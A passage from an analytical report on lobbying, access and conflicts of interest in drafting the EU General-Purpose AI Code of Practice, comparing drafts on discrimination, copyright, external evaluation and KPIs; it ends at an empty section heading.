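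In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail but said it could not interfere in technical content as long as a standard followed the proper procedure and matched the law. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair practical objection, but in making it the Commission admitted that the system depends on people with a stake in the result.

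European Ombudsman Anjinho was dissatisfied with transparency. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes and participant lists. She asked her staff to question Commission officials about their powers to demand more openness.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the outcome, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it subjects their standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.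 The finding covers only how the Commission managed its part of the process, so it does not establish that the committee is balanced, which the public still cannot check.

### Who holds the pen

Trade associations and similar bodies write the GDPR's codes of conduct for the companies they represent. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the companies that will sign a code usually do much of the drafting, though the Commission may invite civil society to take part. In both cases the text can be no stricter than its drafters are willing to accept, unless the authorities send it back.

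In a standards committee, companies draft the text with other members and need their agreement. For the Code, the independent chairs did all the drafting.

| | Who drafts | Whose agreement the draft needs | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Experts nominated by national bodies, many from industry | The experts, by consensus, then the national bodies, by vote | The Commission, before citation |
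| GDPR or platform code of conduct | Mainly industry | The companies or associations behind it | Data protection authorities, or the Commission and national platform regulators |
| The Code | Independent chairs | No participant's | The AI Office and the AI Board, now the Commission with the Board's opinion |

The Code was also more open in that anyone could download its first three drafts, whereas JTC 21's working documents stay on a closed platform until the public enquiry.

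### Would standards suit the companies better?

Following a harmonised standard gives a company legal protection through a presumption of conformity. If Parliament or a member state objected to the standard, the Commission could withdraw it from the Official Journal, which would end the presumption.

Companies' influence over the standards is less certain. The consensus rule lets them hold up a measure they dislike, which they could not do with the Code. Consensus also tends to produce text that is harder to enforce. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". He also said that standards bodies tend to regulate a company's process more than the outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A provider would benefit more from a vague standard that carries a presumption of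 conformity than from a strict code that doesn't.

But the companies on JTC 21 have different interests. They include telecoms firms and medical device makers, which may want to build on general-purpose models and would gain from a standard that made providers hand over more information. Providers had separate workshops on the Code, but in a standards committee they would have to win over their customers, who could block them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon know how these committees work, while Corporate Europe Observatory named nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral among the members it found. A move to standards might well strengthen the older technology companies more than the specialist AI developers.

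Blocking a standard would also achieve less for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. The duties on high-risk systems had not begun to apply when their standards ran late, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 already apply. A provider that stalled a standard because it disliked a measure would be left with the Code and would lack the presumption of conformity that a standard gives.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so that "those who already have a policy can set the frame". By the time the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, the signatories will have spent years building their internal policies around the Code. The Code's text is the most likely first draft, and any concession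 that companies won from the chairs in 2025 could end up in a standard that carries the presumption of conformity.

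## Who had access to the drafters

Access is the chance to make a case to the drafters, and influence is getting them to change the text. A company could spend ten hours with the chairs without changing anything, and a written comment from someone they had never met could lead them to remove a whole measure. Still, someone who can answer a chair's doubts immediately has a better chance of changing the text than someone who can only submit a form. Providers had more of this access than anyone else. People disagree about whether they should have had it, and about how much more a few of them obtained in the last months.

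### Workshops for providers, plenaries for the rest

The AI Office set the conditions for taking part. Providers, and companies that build products on their models, had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest in the subject, while academics needed only relevant expertise. The AI Office has not announced whether it rejected anyone.

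Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants for the first round of drafting, well above the turnout at the opening plenary. The fullest account of how the meetings worked is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with its German counterpart LobbyControl at the end of April 2025. By their count, over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

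Only providers could attend the dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitations included 15 US companies, nearly half the total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon were on it, as were OpenAI, Anthropic and European developers such as Mistral and Finland's Silo AI. About 350 other organisations had no access. They included representatives of small firms and large European companies, as well as campaign groups and academics.

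Everyone else met the chairs mainly in large online plenaries. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an audience-polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, told the investigators that emojis were the only way to react to a speaker. A few people got speaking slots, but the deadline to apply could pass before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

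Voting on questions favours groups that can organise votes, and many participants did not know who else was in the meeting. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Written comments were the most equal channel, since any participant could send them on each draft. The Commission holds about 350 feedback forms on the first draft, 230 general forms on the second and 160 on the third. Later rounds also had separate forms for individual working groups, which may account for part of the decline, but fatigue probably played a role too. Many civil society organisations had one or two people following the entire process. The third draft arrived without notice, and participants had 19 days to comment on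 a text whose safety section alone ran to 61 pages. In a private complaint to Commissioner Virkkunen, the writers' council called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate".

Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. Their single workshop came after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Providers had met the chairs before the first draft existed and again in later rounds, so they could argue about what the Code should contain before its structure was largely settled. By the time of the civil society workshop, Reporters Without Borders had decided to leave the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying let the companies "rubber stamp it".

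### How strong the evidence is

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl relied on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Google and Microsoft had sent their papers to member-state governments, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope had sent one to a Swedish ministry. The papers show that the companies also sought support from governments, which had seats on the AI Board that would later assess the Code. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the text.

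The finding about access is solid. One of the co-chairs responsible for copyright has since confirmed its main point in an article defending the arrangement. According to the article, providers had dedicated workshops, while the chairs met everyone else live only in four plenaries, where few people could speak. The co-chair does not mention the late workshop for civil society but describes the same overall pattern. Several of the investigators' sources also spoke under their own names. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that Pfister Fetz and the novelist Nina George gave interviews, and repeats their complaint that creative workers were "systematically pushed aside".

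Anonymous sources supplied other details, including the claims that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions and that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Both claims are plausible, but people frustrated with a process are likely to remember its worst moments.

The finding about influence needs more caution. The investigators inferred it mostly by comparing the lobbying papers with changes in the third draft, and they finished more than two months before the final text appeared. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had criticised the third draft, calls the final version "more balanced" than its predecessors in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, though it still thought the drafters had put private interests first. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate lobbying, so they would have had little reason to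 dwell on requests that the chairs refused.

The Commission did not answer the investigators before publication. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier later told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The denial of favouring is easier to defend if "favouring" means giving companies more than the Act allowed.

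Google made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers did make up fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations. This could have put them at a disadvantage in the plenaries, where votes decided which questions came up. But the chairs did not decide the text by vote, and providers had workshops where other stakeholders could not outnumber them. Google's private meeting with the Commission was also a kind of access.

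### The last four months

Access after the third draft is much harder to assess. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged on 30 June, ten days before the Code was published, that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access, including bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text".

If this is true, it is more serious than anything in the April investigation. The provider workshops were open to every company on the list, including European ones, and other participants could still read the same public drafts. No public draft appeared between March and July, so a company that saw the text in June could have objected to wording that rightsholders and campaign groups did not know existed.

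Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati named neither a source nor the companies. Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, retired from it in 2025 and may well have heard about the talks from former colleagues. Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. Their article is an opinion piece urging the Commission to resist the companies, and the charge remains an allegation without documents or a named witness.

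The co-chair's account gives it some indirect support. Written and oral exchanges continued after the third draft, and the co-chair believes the published text already reflected the limits of what the main parties would accept, reasoning that they could not otherwise have finished signing and approving it within three weeks. Someone must have had a good idea of what the large providers would tolerate. But the chairs could have learned that from months of workshops and written comments, without showing anyone an unpublished draft.

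### The case for closer contact with providers

The legal defence starts from Article 56(3), which at the time let the AI Office invite "all providers" to participate in the drafting, while others could only "support" it. The verbs suggest that legislators expected providers to work more closely on the text than anyone else. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise. The AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given providers direct access.

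Article 56(3) permits this arrangement but does not require it. The article doesn't mention workshops, and the AI Office could have held one for civil society in every round without breaking any rule. It could also have sent everyone the minutes of the provider meetings. Because the article refers to all providers, it offers no obvious basis for showing a late draft to only a few of them.

There are also practical reasons for closer contact with providers. They alone owe the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and only they can sign the Code. Regulators normally ask the companies that must carry out a measure whether they can. The providers' role was also modest compared with that of industry under the GDPR, where it writes the codes of conduct itself. But the duties exist largely to protect other people. A novelist whose books end up in training data has a direct interest in the copyright measures,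 and a company that builds on a model depends on the provider's documentation.

Providers also know best how their models work and what the technology cannot yet do. This is probably the best reason for meeting them separately, because a chair who has never trained a frontier model could easily write a test that nobody can run. But the same companies benefit if the chairs believe that a measure is impossible. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under the EU's right to erasure, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They add that carmakers have repeatedly called new emission limits unworkable and met them soon afterwards. Inviting independent evaluators to some of the provider workshops would have let the chairs test such claims as providers made them.

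Defenders of the process also stress that the chairs could hold bilateral meetings with anyone who asked. That may have helped some organisations a lot, although there are no public figures on how many meetings took place or with whom. Such access is also more useful to a company with a large policy team. An anonymous source at a non-profit told the investigators that the large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

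#### The chairs' independence

The strongest safeguard was that the chairs did not need any participant's consent. According to the co-chair, they adopted rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, and they did not always write what the Commission wanted. This makes it unlikely that they simply adopted the requests of whoever spent the most time talking to them.

It is weaker evidence about whether the chairs resisted providers in particular, because providers were a small minority of the participants and could easily have liked a rule that most participants rejected. A more useful test is whether the chairs kept measures that providers opposed, which requires comparing the companies' requests with the drafts.

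The chairs cannot easily settle the matter by describing their meetings, because their confidentiality declaration still binds them. They can discuss the process in general terms, as the copyright co-chair's article does, but they would probably need the AI Office's permission to confirm or deny that a company had seen an unpublished draft. The restriction therefore protects any company that did see one, and it also makes it harder for the chairs to answer a false accusation.

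Some of the records can be obtained under the EU's rules on access to documents. In December 2025 a researcher used these rules to ask the Commission for participant lists, survey results and descriptions of the contractors' tasks. The Commission identified relevant files, including minutes of five workshops, but asked the researcher to limit the request to 15 documents. The researcher objected that this was too few for meaningful analysis, and the Commission later sent three batches of attachments. Minutes would show what participants raised in the workshops, but not what was said in private calls or written in drafts sent by email.

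### The contractors

The AI Office also paid outside firms to help run the process. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported in July 2024 that external consultants would manage the drafting. The contract went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The concern about these firms differs from the one about the workshops because they did not write the text themselves but acted as intermediaries between the participants and the chairs.

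Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium handled communications and relations with participants, and collected questions and input for meetings. It also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, the task that gave it the most room to affect the text. The opening consultation alone brought in hundreds of submissions, and an unpaid chair with a few weeks to write the next draft would have had good reason to rely on summaries. A summary that played down an objection could have kept it from the chairs without anyone noticing, though nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

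All three organisations had ties to companies that make general-purpose models:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
- Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024. It describes itself as "a key partner" to technology companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
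- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

An earlier press report had stated that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That could be narrowly true, because a consultancy can earn money by installing Microsoft's products for other companies without Microsoft being its client. It would still have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft. But Wavestone also had an interest in demanding rules, because it advised companies on complying with the AI Act and such rules tend to create more of that work.

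EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to work impartially. The 2022 framework contract also required the consortium to prevent conflicts, and the Commission asked bidders to declare any they had. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who co-wrote a report on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that ties to an industry are not automatically a conflict. He thought that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that the arrangement could be lawful but politically problematic. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond.

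Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced that they would file a complaint with the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet writes that the groups argued in their complaint that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have turned both firms down.

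The complainants had a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman warned against giving policy-related contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. This was probably the case reported in Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. The Commission had hired BlackRock, the US asset manager, to study how bank supervision should take account of environmental and social factors. Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, concluded that the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a conflict of interest. The parallel is imperfect because BlackRock was writing its own study, while the Code's contractors supported independent drafters. The Commission might also use a defence that the European Ombudsman recorded in a 2023 case about a study on competition policy, where the Commission argued that it had taken measures to reduce the risk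 of a conflict.

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about the Code's contractors. The complaint was not among the three ongoing AI inquiries that Anjinho listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of those inquiries concerns the Code, but it covers possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on reporting energy consumption. Anjinho may have declined to open an inquiry into the contractors or closed the case without publicity. Demmke wanted to know whether the consortium told the Commission about its ties and whether the Commission checked them independently. Neither the consortium nor the Commission has publicly said that it did.

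## What companies asked for and what changed in the text

Companies had influence, as opposed to access, if the text changed in ways it would not have without their lobbying. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what the chairs would have written otherwise.

Political scientists often study influence by comparing what a group asked for with what it got, a method called preference attainment. If a company asked the chairs to delete a measure and the next draft no longer contained it, the company counts as successful. The method suits the Code because it needs only documents, and the chairs may not discuss the drafting in detail.

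But a match between request and result doesn't prove that the request caused the result. The chairs may already have planned the deletion, or lawyers may have told them the measure went beyond the Act. The company may have raised a sound technical objection that the chairs would have found anyway. Governments, rightsholders or campaign groups may have wanted the same change. A company that objects to dozens of measures will also see some of them disappear by chance. The method can also miss influence. If the chairs left a strict measure out of the first draft because they expected providers to refuse it, no later change would reveal this.

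Other evidence can help separate these explanations, such as whether the request came before the change, whether the drafters gave a reason for the change, and how they treated other requests based on the same argument.

### The lobby papers

Most of the known demands concern the second draft. Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quoted in their investigation. The published extracts are too general to compare with particular measures. Google and Microsoft were more specific in the papers they sent to member-state governments. Both companies wanted discrimination taken off the list of compulsory risks and objected to the copyright measures.

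Another paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is in the German parliament's lobby register, where organisations file position papers they have sent to politicians and officials. The two-page paper is unsigned, but Google probably wrote it, because the paper's file number is next to that of Google's register entry on the Code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The paper accuses the drafters of reviving "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process". It asks them to make copyright checks subject to "reasonable efforts", drop mandatory third-party risk assessments and stop prescribing how companies should reach their safety goals.

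The same register contains *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page industry paper whose author is unknown. It lists what at least one company or association still wanted in spring 2025.

The chairs signed the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the third draft. The table compares five provisions across these drafts and the final text.

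| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list | On the compulsory list, as a risk from "model propensities" | Optional, "for potential consideration" | Not on the compulsory list, but an example of a risk to consider |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, with "assurances" from the supplier | "Adequate information" about robots.txt | No duty |
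| Copyright-infringing output | "Reasonable downstream copyright measures" | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting, and a ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation, and the ban | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards, and the ban |
| Independent external evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | "Qualified external assessors", but only under certain conditions | Compulsory, with exceptions | Compulsory, with two exemptions |
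| Key performance indicators | Planned | Dozens, several with a "target: 100%" | None | None |

### Discrimination

In the first draft, large-scale discrimination was one of six risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess. The digital rights group CDT (2024) wanted the chairs to broaden the description and objected to the qualifier "large-scale". In the second draft, the chairs kept the risk compulsory but narrowed it, for example by excluding intentional misuse.

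Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged on the optional list. The chairs moved it there in the third draft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a provider now had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

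The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or that both copied from the same source, such as a trade association's template. It is good evidence of how the companies lobbied, but no evidence of why the chairs agreed.

There was also a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small, outdated model can also reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, so on a strict reading discrimination is a serious risk but not one specific to the most advanced models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and Tech Policy Press both inferred that the drafters had read the definition this way, and both rejected that reading. CDT pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act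 mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. The objection is strong, although a recital cannot override a definition in the Act itself.

The legal doubt seems to predate the companies' papers about it. In the second draft, the chairs described manipulation as a risk "specific to high-impact capabilities" but linked discrimination only to "model propensities" (a model's tendencies), and the AI Office reminded the chairs that the Act already defined systemic risk. But providers had been meeting the chairs since before the first draft and may have helped raise the doubt.

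*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the chairs to make "harmful manipulation" optional too, for much the same reasons. It argued that this risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities and depended heavily on how somebody deployed the model. The chairs kept the risk compulsory, which makes it less likely that they made a risk optional whenever companies asked.

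The reaction to the third draft may also have made the chairs more cautious. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested to Commissioner Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025), civil society organisations warned that external assessors would examine only the systemic risks that the provider itself had identified, so a provider that left out discrimination would also avoid outside scrutiny of it. The provider could also argue that it need not tell companies building on its model about that risk.

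The final text softened the change without reversing it. In the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, the same four risks are compulsory, but signatories must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

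Google and Microsoft got most of what they wanted on this point. The most likely explanation is that they reinforced a legal objection that already had some support among the people working on the text. The chairs might have made the change without them.

### Copyright

According to an employers' paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, copyright was the "make or break" chapter. A non-profit representative told the investigators that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

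#### Data from third parties

AI companies collect some of their training data themselves and buy or download other datasets, which may contain pirated works or pages whose owners had opted out. In the first draft, the chairs asked providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset put together by others.

Under the second draft, a provider using a private dataset would ask the supplier for assurances about the copyright status of the contents and whether the supplier had lawful access to them, and then consider whether the answers were plausible. If it could not get sufficient assurances, as was likely with public datasets, it would study the dataset's description and a random sample of the contents. It did not have to check every work.

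Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would force them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* contains a complaint about "substantial liability risk" and a request for "reasonable efforts" instead.

The third draft required providers to make "reasonable efforts", a phrase the chairs had already used in the title of the same measure in the second draft, so the wording does not show a concession to that paper. The important change was to what a provider had to check. Under the second draft, it had to examine whether a dataset complied with EU copyright law. Under the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it had to ask only whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, and looking at the supplier's website could be enough.

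The final text contains no such duty, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) noted in comparing the two versions. Lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* argue that the deletion means unlawful material can enter training data undetected. The companies thus got a bigger change than the one requested in the paper in the German register.

The other explanations are weaker here than for discrimination. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole and mentions opt-outs only "in particular", so a check on acquired data fits its wording. The second draft did not require companies to trace the rights to billions of files, which they could fairly have called impossible. Rightsholders wanted stricter checks. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and often disagrees with rightsholders, also criticised the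 Code's focus on crawling in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025).

Of the five provisions, this is probably the one where industry influence is most likely. But the chairs deleted the check between the third draft and the final text, and nobody has documented their reason. They may have decided that a check limited to robots.txt was too weak to be worth keeping.

#### Lawful access

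Google and Microsoft also opposed a commitment in the second draft to make reasonable efforts to "ensure lawful access to copyright-protected content". In the third draft, the chairs replaced it with a promise not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls. Corporate Europe Observatory listed the original commitment among the companies' targets, and the change can look like a simple lobbying victory.

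But COMMUNIA (2025) also welcomed the change. It had criticised the old wording because it could produce conflicting interpretations of what "lawful" access means in EU copyright law. The chairs may have found this legal objection, from a group with no commercial stake in AI models, more persuasive than the companies' complaints.

The final version is also broader than the third draft's. According to Paul, Weiss, signatories must now respect technical measures against unauthorised acts in general, including copying, not only those that restrict access.

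#### Infringing output

A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them, for instance by printing several pages of a novel on request. The chairs included two measures against this in the second draft. Providers had to make "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it can repeat them, and to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms and conditions.

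The third draft kept this prohibition but added an exemption for open-source models. The chairs combined it with the measure on overfitting, and weakened only the overfitting measure to "reasonable efforts". Providers now had to make such efforts to reduce the risk that a model would memorise works and repeatedly produce infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl mistakenly reported that the prohibition itself had been turned into "reasonable efforts".

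The chairs made the first part firmer again in the final text. Signatories must implement "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards, which Paul, Weiss contrast with the "reasonable efforts" of the third draft. Providers now have to put safeguards in place rather than just try to, though lawyers could argue about whether the new wording is stricter than the original "best efforts".

#### The rightsholders' lobbying

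Rightsholders also lobbied, and some of the final changes match their demands. In a statement, STM, an association of academic publishers, criticized the phrase "reasonable efforts" and concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". The chairs strengthened the measure on infringing output and removed "reasonable efforts" from the commitment to keep crawlers away from piracy sites. Signatories must now exclude the sites that commitment covers.

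Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' organisation, had raised a different problem with that commitment in its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*. The commitment covered only sites that courts or public authorities had recognised as infringing. Because court cases take a long time, a new piracy site could supply training data for years before anyone had to block it. The chairs made the duty firmer in the final text but kept this limit.

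If a change that matches a company's request is evidence of corporate influence, then these changes are also evidence of the rightsholders' influence. The cause is just as uncertain here, since the chairs may have decided independently that the third draft was too weak. But the copyright chapter became stricter on several points during the months when the providers allegedly had the best access, which makes it harder to argue that they controlled it.

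### Independent external evaluation

The evidence about what caused the changes is stronger for external evaluation, because the chairs gave their reasons. Their first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before a provider released a model with systemic risk. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for such audits. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which providers read as leaving the choice to them.

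In the second draft, the chairs limited the duty to two situations. A provider needed external assessors for a risk if it could not show that its model posed no more of that risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own staff and explain why.

In an explanation published beside the new text, the chairs wrote that providers in particular had worried that there were still too few qualified assessors and that the measure could become a system of prior approval. Other participants had continued to demand mandatory testing. The chairs wrote that "to address these concerns" they had clarified when external assessment was necessary, and that the result agreed with their reading of Recital 114.

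This is stronger evidence of influence than any match between a lobby paper and a draft, because the chairs who changed the text linked the change to the providers' objections. They also had a legal argument, and the shortage of qualified assessors was a real difficulty that they had raised in an open question in the first draft. The evidence does not show how much each reason counted.

The second draft records another concession of this kind. Originally, providers had to send the AI Office the same safety report that they used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into a model's risks before staff could start it. The chairs removed the requirement and instead asked providers to include the reasoning behind their decision. The chairs didn't name the respondents, but the warning concerned how providers work internally,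 which suggests that it came from companies. If the warning was correct, the companies' influence on the Code may have made models safer.

However, industry did not achieve its larger aim of making external evaluation voluntary. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* opposed the second draft's mandatory third-party assessments, but the chairs kept them in the third. The trade association techUK (2025) told its members that companies would have to use independent external experts. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that other industry bodies complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments.

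*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* again asked the chairs to encourage external assessment rather than require it. Campaigners lobbied for the opposite. In a 2025 entry in the German lobby register, the Future of Life Institute called for mandatory testing by qualified, independent third parties.

The final Code requires independent external evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A provider can go without an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions resemble conditions the chairs wrote into the second draft. The providers' objections to the first draft seem to have had a lasting effect, but later attempts to make evaluation voluntary failed.

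### Key performance indicators

The second draft contained dozens of key performance indicators (KPIs), including 16 in the copyright section, meant to help track whether a company had carried out each measure. Some would have given outsiders a useful way to hold a company to its promises. Under one, for example, independent assessors should get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances.

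Others mostly measured paperwork. One tracked the percentage of the safety commitments for which a company's safety framework described procedures, with a target of 100%. A company could have reached that target by describing poor procedures for every commitment.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* argued that the KPIs created "perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. It called for indicators that were linked to the goals of safety and transparency but did not prescribe how to achieve them. The chairs went further and deleted every KPI from the third draft. None returned in the final text, where the chairs also replaced much of the remaining safety detail with general principles, according to Paul, Weiss.

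This is difficult to attribute to the companies. When the chairs published the KPIs, they called them "preliminary" and strongly encouraged feedback. They warned in the same draft that companies might find ways around badly designed measures and indicators. The chairs may simply have concluded that they could not write good KPIs in time.

The two copyright chairs, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, explained in the third draft that they had moved features of some key performance indicators into the measures. For example, a signatory still had to describe its copyright policy in a single document and tell rightsholders how to complain. But it no longer had to document which piracy sites it had excluded from crawling.

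Political pressure for a simpler text could also explain why the chairs cut the KPIs, but it is hard to separate from lobbying. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, she did so a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. Even if the chairs cut the KPIs because the Commission wanted a lighter Code, the companies may still have contributed indirectly.

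### Other wins and losses

The companies had more success with transparency. According to Paul, Weiss, every change the chairs made to the Transparency chapter between the third draft and the final text softened it. The chairs made all disclosures subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, a safeguard that *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* had demanded throughout the Code. The second draft also required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but from the third draft onwards the chairs only encouraged this.

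The companies failed to get the opt-out duty removed. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* called compliance with third-party opt-outs "unworkable", but signatories must still obey suitable opt-out signals besides robots.txt.

The result on incident reporting was mixed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the chairs to drop reports on near misses, where a model almost causes serious harm, and to limit reporting to confirmed incidents. Paul, Weiss's list of reportable events in the final text does not include near misses. But it includes cases where a model probably contributed to serious harm, so a provider cannot wait to confirm the connection before reporting.

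Twelve digital-sector associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. This is weak evidence of how much companies had won, because lobbyists who expect another round of drafting have a reason to sound dissatisfied.

Leading members of the European Parliament had negotiated the Act and objected to the third draft, so they had less reason to exaggerate in the companies' favour. In July they judged that "despite intense lobbying, time pressure, and geopolitical tensions", the AI Office and the drafters had produced a compromise that "retains core protections". Their judgement fits the evidence on external evaluation and the four compulsory risks. But the MEPs had also spent years on the Act and wanted companies to sign the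 Code, so they had an interest in presenting it as a success.

Their verdict also rests on a different comparison from the complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the Code was weakened. Those two groups mainly compared the third draft with the second, in which the chairs had added far more detail and most of the indicators. Compared with the first draft, the final Code is firmer on infringing output, weaker on discrimination and third-party datasets, and more specific about when a provider can avoid external evaluation.

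## The bargaining power of companies that could refuse to sign

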